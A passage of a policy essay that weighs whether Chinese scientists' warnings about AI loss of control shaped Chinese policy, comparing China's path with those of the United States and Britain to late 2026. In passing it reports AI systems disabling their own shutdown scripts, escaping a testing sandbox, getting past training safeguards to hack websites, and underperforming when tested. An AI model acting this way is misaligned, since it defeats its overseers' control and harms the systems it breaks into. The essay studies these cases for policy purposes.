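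Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also began with criticism, condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" on 14 September, the day TC260 released its framework. Asked about the warnings the next day, he said that AI's rapid progress made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control." ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) also quotes him as saying that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

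These responses are consistent, since Beijing could accept that AI might get out of control and still object to letting American companies set the pace of development. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could leave Chinese companies behind while export controls remained in place. Even the Global Times used the scientists' vocabulary, arguing that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". Chinese officials wanted the United Nations to have the main role, but China also had its own candidate, the World AI Cooperation Organization. DW lists Russia, Brazil, 12 Asian countries and 10 African countries among its founding signatories.

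The suspicion was partly reasonable. Trump had just dismissed the warnings and declared "Whoever wins AI, wins!", so a Chinese official could doubt that American restraint would last even if Chinese companies joined in. But Trump's remarks also count against the idea of a coordinated American strategy, because he was attacking the proposal that China Daily thought would serve American dominance. Neither editorial answered the companies' argument that the technology was moving too fast for existing safeguards, an argument close to what TC260 wrote in its preface the same week.

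CNA points out that in 2023, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules, and released several major products once the rules took effect. The regulator delayed deployment but left research alone. Anthropic wanted independent monitors inside AI companies, which China has not proposed for its own. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the Reuters report that CNA carried, adds that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. A developer has much more control over the result when it commissions its own assessor than when it has a permanent monitor on its premises.

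Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, presented the danger as mainly foreign. In an article of 13 September, he warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security. In *Qiushi* the year before, he had written about AI's effect on civilisation and the balance of power without such specific targets. His new warning about hacking is plausible. It gives a security official good reasons to strengthen networks and support Chinese models, but no particular reason to restrain those models.

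Chinese models had the same problem too. Researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. Open Chinese models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Both facts are relevant to whether Beijing should let companies keep publishing their best systems.

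By 29 October, AI Safety in China had reported new Chinese export controls on AI and commented that they were "not the end of open weight". In July, Arcesati had asked whether the discussion of such controls came from concern about alignment or from fear of losing technology to competitors. Export controls are better suited to keeping technology from competitors than to alignment, since they restrict who abroad can obtain a model but do not address how it behaves at home.

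### Talks with the United States

Xi and Trump agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. The two governments had last held formal talks on AI risk in May 2024, and later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. China's announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said its aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to people outside governments. The Wire China cites American media reports that the topics planned for the summit included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, but these reports were not officially confirmed.

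Chinese academics tried to influence the agenda in print. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's AI Safety in China, collects their proposals from the days around the visit. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. She also warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia and to agree on red lines. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging test methods and incident reports, but said China would not accept a review system defined by the United States alone.

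The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, published the essay that came closest to the scientists' warnings. The essay said that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and that only China and the United States could lead an effective response. It cited the International AI Safety Report, on which Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi had advised, so scientific advice reached the foreign policy debate without any of the scientists having to take part in the talks.

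At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, who has access to both diplomats and scientists, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI noted in May that the format and participants of the dialogue were still unclear, so her access did not guarantee that she or any of the scientists would take part.

In mid-September ETV Bharat expected AI governance to come up again at Xi and Trump's planned meeting in Washington. On 15 October, after the summit, AI Safety in China still asked in a headline what came next for the talks. Xiao and Cai had suggested in May that the two governments set up a way to communicate about AI incidents. The governments could probably agree on that more easily than on limits to their models, because neither would have to open its laboratories to the other.

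## Did the scientists change policy?

Between 2021 and 2026, the idea of keeping AI under human control moved from a clause in one ministry's ethics norms into Xi's speeches. Scientists who had warned of catastrophe were close to officials for much of that time, but the public record supports only a limited claim about their influence. Academics on an official committee wrote a sentence that Xi later used almost word for word, and the signatories of the IDAIS statements probably shaped what CnAISDA discussed. There is no good evidence that the scientists brought about any binding duty on developers.

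### The case for influence

The signatories and the state's own experts overlap more than a list of committee seats suggests. When Zeng Yi became head of Beijing's new safety institute in September 2024, his deputy was Wei Kai, who also ran the AI research institute at CAICT, according to Concordia AI. Late in 2025 Zeng, who had signed the first three IDAIS statements, co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which is organised by the CAC, the lead regulator. He and about 40 other experts warned that advanced AI posed risks to strategic stability "and even human survival", the same argument the IDAIS statements had made.

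The foreign ministry probably relies on this group more than any other part of the government does. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to who matters in the coming talks with the United States, describes the ministry as short of technical capacity and heavily dependent on outside experts, including Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua.

The timing of two similar calls for early warning adds little support to the claim of influence. CnAISDA's founders called for early warning of catastrophic risks in February 2025, and Xi asked for a system of "early risk warning" in April. Singer and colleagues took his speech as a sign that the group might be influencing the leadership. But the Chinese term, *yujing* (预警), is ordinary emergency-planning vocabulary that officials had used for years. The ethics norms of 2021 had an article on early warning, and the Third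 Plenum used the idea for biological threats.

Shared wording is better evidence of influence when the words are unusual. In March 2024 the Beijing signatories asked governments to register models above a certain level of computing power or capability. Six months later TC260 recommended registering systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", in the English text reprinted in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025). The CAC's existing registry was not based on such a threshold, and nothing in the party's slogans about AI implies one. But both expert draft laws also had special requirements for systems above a certain size, so TC260 may have taken the idea from law professors. That would still be academic influence, but not by the scientists who signed the red lines.

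A second match is in the 2026 framework, where TC260 promised to study "consensus" guidelines for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). One passage in the Chinese text of CnAISDA's Paris initiative combines a scientific consensus on red lines with a warning about "catastrophic" systems. The party's older language on AI does not mention catastrophe. By 2026, though, the word was common in international reports that the drafters could have read.

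### The human-control clause, step by step

The clause is a good test because different people used it over time with almost the same wording. It may instead have come from the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable", which Xi applied to AI in 2018, three years before the clause appeared.

In the 2021 norms, the clause appears under a heading about making AI "controllable and trustworthy". The same committee had already listed safety and controllability among its 2019 principles. A drafter who had never thought about superintelligence could have written the clause by spelling out what "controllable" meant. Showing that the scientists' fears produced it would require an early draft, meeting minutes or a participant's account linking it to machines escaping control, and no such evidence is public. At this step, the slogan explains the clause about as well as the scientists do, except that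 the slogan doesn't specify who should have control. Officials often meant the nation, but the committee wrote that it should be humans.

The next step, from the norms to Xi's initiative of October 2023, is much better evidence that academics' wording was passed on. The sentence in the initiative is so close to the one in the norms that somebody involved in the drafting had probably seen the norms or a text based on them. The slogan cannot explain the similarity, because the drafters used it separately in the preamble, which calls for improving the "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" of AI in the Chinese text carried by Secrss. The drafters would have had less reason to add the clause if they had thought that "controllability" already covered the point, although party texts can be repetitive.

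How the sentence got there is unknown. It may have come through Xue Lan, who had chaired the committee that wrote it. His institute advised the foreign ministry, which would normally work on a diplomatic text. Confirming this would require a memo from the institute or a draft that changed after Xue saw it. An official looking for safe language could also have copied the sentence from the science ministry's published norms. The academics supplied the words in either case, but their advice would have influenced the decision to use them only in the first.

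After Xi adopted the sentence, officials credited him with it. At Bletchley two weeks later, vice-minister Wu Zhaohui referred to Xi's initiative when he called for human control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, although his own ministry had published the sentence in 2021. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance from the CAICT AI research institute that Wei Kai directed, opens by crediting Xi's initiative with the slogan, the call for safe, reliable, controllable and fair AI. This is normal etiquette in Chinese official writing, so a researcher who follows the citations will end at Xi even when an idea began elsewhere.

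The sentence about human control could also change meaning as it spread. In the first AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 advised users in government departments and critical infrastructure to make sure that AI products operate "under human authorization". The framework's table of risks and remedies lists emergency controls on AI systems in those same sectors as the technical remedy for AI becoming uncontrollable in the future. Such controls would be useful if software failed at a power station, but the scientists were worried about a very different problem, a system that improves itself and deceives its testers.

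When Xi spoke in Shanghai in July 2026, he had been calling for human control of AI for almost three years and needed no scientist to suggest it. The official account of the speech is *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The new element was "loss of control". Xi's slogan that AI should be "controllable" only partly explains this, because it implies a fear of losing control that he had not expressed in public for eight years. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, warned publicly of loss of control three months later, and Geoffrey Hinton raised human control with a vice-minister that summer. Either man's concerns might have reached Xi. The text of Zheng's lecture, or a briefing note from before January 2026, when Xi reportedly first raised loss of control, would help to show whether they did.

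### Who drafted the frameworks

The three AI Safety Governance Frameworks name the scientists' concerns more explicitly than any other Chinese official texts, so it matters who wrote them. Geopolitechs reports that TC260 led the drafting of the first and consulted the AI community until it had broad agreement. According to the CAC's announcement, the national computer emergency response centre brought together specialist AI bodies, research institutes and companies for the second. TC260 describes the drafting of the third in similar terms.

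These descriptions give types of organisation and hardly any names. Sheehan and Singer found that the second framework's acknowledgements include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies. They name Alibaba and Huawei, but nobody from either company signed the red lines. Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would fit this description, but Sheehan and Singer do not say that either took part. Even if Tsinghua did, that would not show whether Andrew Yao worked on the text or someone with no connection to him did.

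None of these accounts names a red-line signatory as a drafter. The nearest documented link is Zhou Bowen, who did not sign but chairs TC260's working group on AI safety and runs a laboratory where two of the Venice signatories worked. The working group is so large that membership is weak evidence of influence. According to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), over 350 people from more than 200 organisations attended the group's May 2026 meeting in Shanghai, which had 16 proposed national standards to discuss.

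Scientists can help draft standards and achieve little, as an earlier set shows. The China Media Project found that two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan contributed to the 2025 generative AI standards. The finished standards left out the passage on frontier risks from TC260's earlier technical document. The two scientists may have argued for keeping it and lost, or they may have worked on something else.

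Xi Jinping's wording is easier to find in these texts than the scientists'. TC260 opened the principles of its third framework with a phrase about "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security and another about giving development and safety equal weight, both taken directly from Xi's 2023 initiative. The registration threshold comes closest to repeating the scientists' statements, but it matches them only loosely.

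### Rival explanations

Several motives would have led Chinese officials to talk more about AI safety even if no scientist had warned them. Most would have produced similar speeches, so it is more useful to compare cases where different motives would have led officials to say or do different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| The scientists' influence | Officials adopt demands that are particular to the scientists, such as safety cases or a third of research budgets for safety |
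| The wish for a seat in global forums | Warnings are stronger for foreign audiences and cluster around international events |
| The party's concern with control and stability | Officials regulate content and social order first, and cover dangers the scientists never raised |
| Competition between regulators | Each agency stresses the risks in its own field and publishes to defend its role |
| New capabilities and incidents | Texts change soon after an event, and the new passages match it |

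Judged by what they proposed, the scientists had little influence on policy outside CnAISDA. Beijing took up the parts of their message that burdened Chinese developers least. TC260 recommended registration above a threshold, but it named no capability at which a developer must stop. Regulators did not require safety cases, and no official text set a target of spending a third of research budgets on safety.

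China's wish for a seat in global forums explains CnAISDA well, including its launch in Paris and the firmer English wording of its initiative. Singer and colleagues credit the scientists with a great deal but still think this wish was the main reason the government backed CnAISDA. The same motive fits China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration and part of Xi's 2026 speech, which Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, described as a vision of AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance.

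Foreign prestige is a much weaker explanation for the second framework. If TC260 had mainly wanted to impress foreigners, it could have waited a week and released the text at the UN General Assembly. Instead, it released the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event, and China used the UN meetings to present an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", a vague plan for spreading the use of AI. Prestige also doesn't obviously explain why officials added AI to the national emergency plan or began work on a mandatory standard for agents.

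The party's concern with control explains more of what regulators enforced than the scientists' warnings do. The binding rules began with online content, and the first framework covered threats to traditional views of childbirth and education, which no IDAIS statement had mentioned. Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Because the party already had this reason to oppose uncontrollable AI, scientists may have found it easier to warn Beijing about loss of control than outsiders would expect.

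But officials with only a general wish for control would not know that a model might deliberately perform badly when it notices a test. They have to get that kind of detail from elsewhere, and possible sources include the scientists and their students, company engineers, and foreign safety reports.

Competition between regulators mostly explains who publishes and how often. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC uses the yearly framework to maintain its influence while it holds back on new binding rules. In 2024, the head of the CAC listed leaks of personal information, false information and breaches of intellectual property as misuses of generative AI. His agency was already responsible for at least the first two. An agency may also benefit from finding new threats, especially if, like the CAC, it has a short reporting line to the top leadership.

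If competition between the agencies were the main cause, they would probably stress different dangers. But in May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that named loss of control among the risks of AI agents. Xi had raised the subject before they did, which suggests they were following him.

Events are the strongest explanation for the changes since 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) presented the second framework as a response to rapid breakthroughs in AI, and the framework's additions match that year's developments, especially the spread of open models. The third framework, which came after OpenClaw, covers agents at length and gives recent cases of models that refused to shut down. Sixth Tone reports from the 2026 Shanghai conference that Brian Tse of Concordia AI had seen more discussion in China of cybersecurity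 and critical infrastructure, particularly the risks from frontier models. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits Anthropic's Mythos model with putting AI safety back on the agenda between the US and Chinese governments in May.

Some of China's statements on AI risk came before the events that might seem to explain them. The human-control clause of 2021 came before ChatGPT. Xi reportedly raised loss of control in January 2026, months before the summit where attendees were preoccupied with Mythos. His July speech could not have been a response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face either. According to OpenAI's August report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July, three days after he spoke, that its own agents were probably responsible. Steady progress in what models could do may have worried him, but his concern did not begin with Mythos or the break-in.

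Events also make the scientists' influence look larger than it was. When AI models get much better at hacking, computer scientists and regulators start to worry and write about cyberattacks at about the same time. The London signatories warned of such a jump in June 2026, and TC260 gave AI-driven attacks their own heading in September. Both could have been reacting to the same models, so the dates alone don't show that the scientists persuaded TC260.

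Even so, a vice-minister who hears that a model has disabled its shutdown script needs someone to tell him whether this is a programming error or an early sign of something worse. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of self-replication gave Chinese regulators evidence from a state-backed source, which they may have trusted more than a report from an American company. After 2024, as models kept behaving in worrying ways, scientists most plausibly mattered by helping officials decide which cases to take seriously. This kind of influence would leave few traces in the wording of policy texts.

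### What the sceptics say

Geopolitechs gave the bluntest assessment of the scholars' influence in September 2025, when it wrote that many of their discussions seemed to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". It also expected the new world AI organisation to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The scientists would then lose their clearest institutional success.

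The judgement is sound on the national AI law. Scholars had been producing drafts since 2023, and the legislature had passed none of them. It is less convincing on standards, because the same article describes TC260 collecting views from the AI community for the first framework. Academics who fail to win public support for a law can still influence a technical document. Geopolitechs also described the overall mood without tracing particular rules to their sources. Sheehan traced the rules on recommendation algorithms and found that labour sociologists had helped change them. A public scandal contributed to that change, though, and China has so far had no such scandal over frontier AI risk.

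The China Media Project questions what officials mean by safety. Its researcher Alex Colville disputed Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's claim that China cares about "the same safety risks as us". Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models offered none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's named some but added government-sponsored ones. Zhipu's model also answered a separate question by denying that Taiwan had a "democratization process".

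Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines, so the same company can worry about catastrophe and build a model that follows the party's line. This also answers Colville's objection, since official safety includes political control but covers other concerns too. The Third Plenum's decision dealt with generative AI's content and AI safety in separate parts, and a model that rewrites its shutdown script is a problem under any ideology. The objection remains strong for the binding rules, under which a company has to satisfy the censors before it can launch a model.

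Colville also cites Benjamin Hilton, an AI safety strategist, who counts authoritarian governments' use of AI to manipulate information among the catastrophic risks. On that view, part of what Beijing calls safety adds to the danger. The reply does not address this point. In their joint statements, the scientists concentrated on misuse and loss of control and said little about harm from a state that has full control of its AI. Academics who advise the party were unlikely to keep their access if they raised the subject.

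Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States. In China, the CAC, the police and the economic planners can give orders but lack specialists in testing frontier models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zeng's institute have the expertise but cannot give developers orders. The foreign ministry can negotiate with Washington but cannot direct the agencies that would have to carry out an agreement. If this is right, a warning could persuade the whole Politburo and still lead to few requirements for developers, because no agency has both the expertise to write them and the power to enforce them.

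Officials' lack of technical expertise, more than indifference, may explain the gap between what China says about AI risk and what its rules require. It also gives the scientists an opening, because officials who cannot judge a model themselves have to rely on someone else's judgement. Asia Society regards Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhou as the most likely source of working-level expertise for the talks with Washington, and suggests watching whether Zeng joins the Chinese team. His inclusion would show access at a higher level than the scientists have had in AI diplomacy so far. Any influence he had would have to be judged by what China then proposed.

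### What closed policymaking hides

Outsiders cannot see most of the evidence that could settle these questions, such as early drafts, internal memos and the texts of Politburo lectures. The 2023 rules on generative AI were a partial exception, because the CAC published a draft that anyone could compare with the final text, which is not possible for Xi's speeches.

Interviews can fill some of the gap. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens for their history of CnAISDA and reviewed hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They used these to reconstruct the competition to become the national institute, which no official had described, and to suggest a likely government sponsor before any official had publicly confirmed the state's support.

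The method has a bias that is hard to remove, because people who built an institution tend to remember their own part as important and are also the most willing to talk. Officials who approved it, or who blocked something more ambitious, are much less likely to meet a researcher from an American think tank. The study's finding that the government backed CnAISDA's founders mainly to take part in global discussions may be its most credible, because it is the least flattering to them.

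Interviews are most useful for establishing the order of events. A researcher can separately ask two people who worked on a text whether a sentence was already in the draft when a scientist first saw it. Interviews are much less useful for establishing motives, especially Xi's. Even a professor whose memo reached a Politburo member may never learn what happened to it, because a leader's handwritten instruction goes to the officials who have to act on it and not necessarily to the memo's author.

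## China's path beside those of the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain make policy much more openly than China does, so their records help in judging China's. Leading scientists from all three countries signed many of the same warnings in 2023, and all three governments then faced the same advances in AI, but their policies diverged.

### The West to the end of 2025

Frontier AI risk rose to prominence in the West in about six months. In May 2023, the heads of the main American AI companies joined scientists in signing the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any model known at the time had used, and to share the results of their safety tests. Days later, governments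 at Bletchley Park signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but, like the May statement, placed no duty on developers. Britain and the United States also announced their safety institutes.

American support for AI safety policy fell faster. Donald Trump rescinded the order, including its reporting duty, within hours of taking office in January 2025. In February, Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Singer and colleagues report that the American institute's founding director resigned shortly after the change of president. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the institute kept many of its core functions. The United States had also promised $11 million to the international network of safety institutes, but $3.8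 million was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration had largely dismantled.

Britain changed much less. Three days after Vance's speech, it renamed its own body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. The new name followed the political mood, but the institute kept testing models, and its remit still covered the dangers that most worried the scientists. However, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models and had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

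American states were meanwhile moving in the opposite direction from Washington. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law took effect in January 2026. Trump tried to stop such laws with a December 2025 order that directs the Justice Department to challenge them in court (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*).

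### Concern returns in 2026

Frontier risk became an urgent political subject again in 2026, when AI agents attacked real systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged in September that another OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

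In October, the British government began to consider whether to cover loss of control in a cybersecurity bill for essential services such as hospitals. Later that month, it added £120 million for the AI Security Institute in its budget. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no legal power to stop them.

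On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, quoting government scientists. In a letter dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) had advised him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though this remained "highly uncertain". The institute added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

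10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gave his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Chinese science ministry's expert committee had published almost the same sentence in 2021. A government can evidently adopt this principle whether or not it has a law to back it.

Britain still had no such law. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps, including no legal right to examine a model and no power to stop an unsafe one. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The MPs wanted a separate regulator that could pause risky training as well as block a release.

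When company heads called for a slower pace in September, President Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). He told an industry conference the same month that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax" (quoted in Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). He preferred to let companies police themselves, and on 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*). The American government was now relying on an instrument much like the Chinese company pledge of December 2024.

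Federal testing was voluntary too. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, so that security agencies can secretly assess its hacking abilities. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out the testing centre's new head in April, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials also reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a budget of about $10 million a year. That is roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

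The administration did use compulsion once, when the Commerce Department invoked export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Asia Society attributes the order to fear that foreign adversaries and others could "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The order restricted who could use a finished model but set no safety standard for building one.

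Pressure for binding rules came from the states and Congress. New York began requiring developers to register in November, ahead of a frontier AI law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. In the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which became public two days before the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI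 also excluded unreleased models.

Trump softened his position slightly after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. He said he did not mind guardrails unless they put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. At a summit in Shenzhen days later, he again opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

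### The three countries on one scale

The table rates each country on the four-step scale: being heard (1), wording taken up (2), institutions created (3) and binding duties on developers (4). Each cell shows the highest step reached on frontier risk, so rules on online content do not count.

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Step 3: safety institute announced; reporting duty ordered but not yet in force | Step 3: safety institute, with plans to test models | Step 2: human control in Xi's initiative; Bletchley signature |
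| Late 2024 | Step 4, narrowly: duty to report the largest training runs and test results. Missing: a public account of what companies reported | Step 3: institute testing models with companies' consent; a law promised | Step 2, nearing 3: Third Plenum clause, first framework, a city-backed institute in Beijing. Missing: which risks the plenum meant |
| Late 2025 | Step 3: reporting duty repealed; renamed institute still testing; California's law passed but not in force | Step 3: renamed institute still testing; no bill | Step 3: CnAISDA, with no known staff or budget of its own; second framework. Missing: which department backed CnAISDA |
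| Late 2026 | Step 4 in California, with New York starting; step 3 in Washington, where testing and the accord are voluntary | Step 3: more money for testing; no legal access to models | Step 3, nearing 4: compulsory ethics reviews, third framework, mandatory agent standard in drafting. Missing: whether the reviews examine loss of control, and when the standard will be ready |

Countries on the same step can differ widely. Britain and China were both on step 3 in late 2025, but Britain had an institute with more than a hundred staff, while China had a network that relied on time lent by its members. China's ethics reviews are also hard to classify because they are mandatory for companies but may not cover loss of control. Counting them as step 4 would put China ahead of Britain in late 2026, which seems too generous given how much more testing Britain does.

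The scale also leaves out the power to delay a public launch, which matters in practice. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has this power, as chatbot developers found in 2023. The British institute doesn't, and no American agency has it on a standing basis. Trump was therefore wrong to tell CBS in November that China "has no guardrails". It would have been more accurate to say that China had few binding ones against catastrophe. The CAC built its process to check content, but it could delay a model for other reasons if the leadership wanted it to.

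### Three descriptions of China's path

China put growth first in 2025, as the United States did, but it did not repudiate its earlier statements on safety. The leadership celebrated DeepSeek, the State Council launched its AI Plus plan, and a national AI law no longer appeared on the legislative schedule. These events are some evidence that concern about AI risk rose and fell in China as it did in the West. But official warnings became more detailed in the same year. The government added AI safety to the national emergency plan, Xi asked for monitoring and early warning, and TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle. No Chinese leader gave a speech like Vance's, and the scientists who had signed the warnings kept their posts.

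A second description, a delayed rise in which China follows the West's course a year or two behind, fits only part of the evidence. It fits CnAISDA well, since that came 15 months after Britain and the United States announced their institutes and its founders presented it as their counterpart. It also fits Xi's first public use of "loss of control" in July 2026. But China was early with the principle of human control. The human-control clause dates from 2021, and Xi adopted it two weeks before Bletchley. Regulators in Beijing also named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, whereas a simple delay would have China reacting to agents a year or two after the West.

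The third description, in which the wording strengthened slowly but had little binding force, fits the years from 2023 to 2025 best. Each main text was at least as specific about frontier risk as the one before, but none required developers to test for it. Developers did not fill that gap voluntarily. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined in Paris in February 2025, but AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of the three had fulfilled them. Compliance was uneven elsewhere too.

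Some facts count against this description as well. The climb was uneven, since the drafters of the generative AI standards dropped a passage on frontier risks in 2024 and never restored it. "Slow" is also debatable. In two years, TC260 went from not ruling out a future AI that competes for control to listing models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts, while Congress passed no major AI safeguards. China also went beyond words in 2026, making ethics reviews compulsory in April and starting to prepare a mandatory standard for agents. If that standard covers loss of control in the scientists' sense, the second description will fit better than it does now, because binding rules will have followed the institution, as in a delayed version of the American rise. If not, the third will still fit.

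### Why China had no visible fall

A change of government ended Biden's order in the United States. Asia Society reports that the official AI talks China and the United States began in Geneva in May 2024 did not survive the transition either, mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff had run them, rather than institutions with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. China had no change of government. Xi had personally endorsed human control of AI in 2023 and was still in power three years later, so there was no successor who might discard the idea because a rival had championed it.

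A change of government is not enough to cause a fall. In Britain, Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024 and Burnham became prime minister in 2026, yet the institute ended the period with more money than it had at the start. Biden's order was more exposed because his successor could revoke it with a signature and wanted to. China's policy is similarly exposed because so much of it depends on what Xi says. His staying in office has protected the policy's language so far, but would not if he changed his mind.

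A second proposed reason is that Chinese companies do little open lobbying. American developers can oppose a rule in public, and Asia Society expects many in the industry to resist the classified testing in the June order. Chinese companies do influence policy. They objected to the draft rules on generative AI in 2023 and won large concessions. But there is little public evidence of how they exert this influence, and it supports the claim that their lobbying is less visible without showing that it is weaker.

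Company lobbying explains American policy less well in 2026 than in 2025. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were asking for a slower pace, and the president refused. His main argument was competition with China, which he could make without the industry's help. China's leaders could also argue that they needed to catch up, but they still allowed regulators to write more about loss of control, so fear of losing a race does not by itself stop a government from discussing safety.

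Chinese advisers also can't campaign against the leadership. University presidents are generally party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, and universities align their research priorities with national goals. Andrew Yao can tell a state-backed conference that humanity may be eliminated, but he can't organise voters against the AI Plus plan, and there is no sign that he wants to.

Americans who lost the argument in Washington in 2025 could take it elsewhere, and some turned to state legislatures. By November 2026, AI had become an election issue. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the main concerns,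 so the vote was not mainly about loss of control. But the election gave safety advocates a new opening. Even Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

This difference explains the quieter debate in China better than the direction of policy. Advisers who never oppose the leadership in public can't suffer a public defeat. If they lost in private, they would also find it much harder to recover, because they have no state legislature or opposition party to turn to.

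The most convincing reason is that China had committed itself to very little. The United States imposed a duty on developers and then repealed it. Britain imposed none, and its retreat in 2025 consisted of renaming its AI Safety Institute and delaying a bill. China's frameworks were voluntary, CnAISDA had no budget to cut, and the company pledge didn't specify when a firm would have to withhold a model. Officials who wanted faster growth had nothing to gain by attacking these arrangements, because they required almost nothing of developers.

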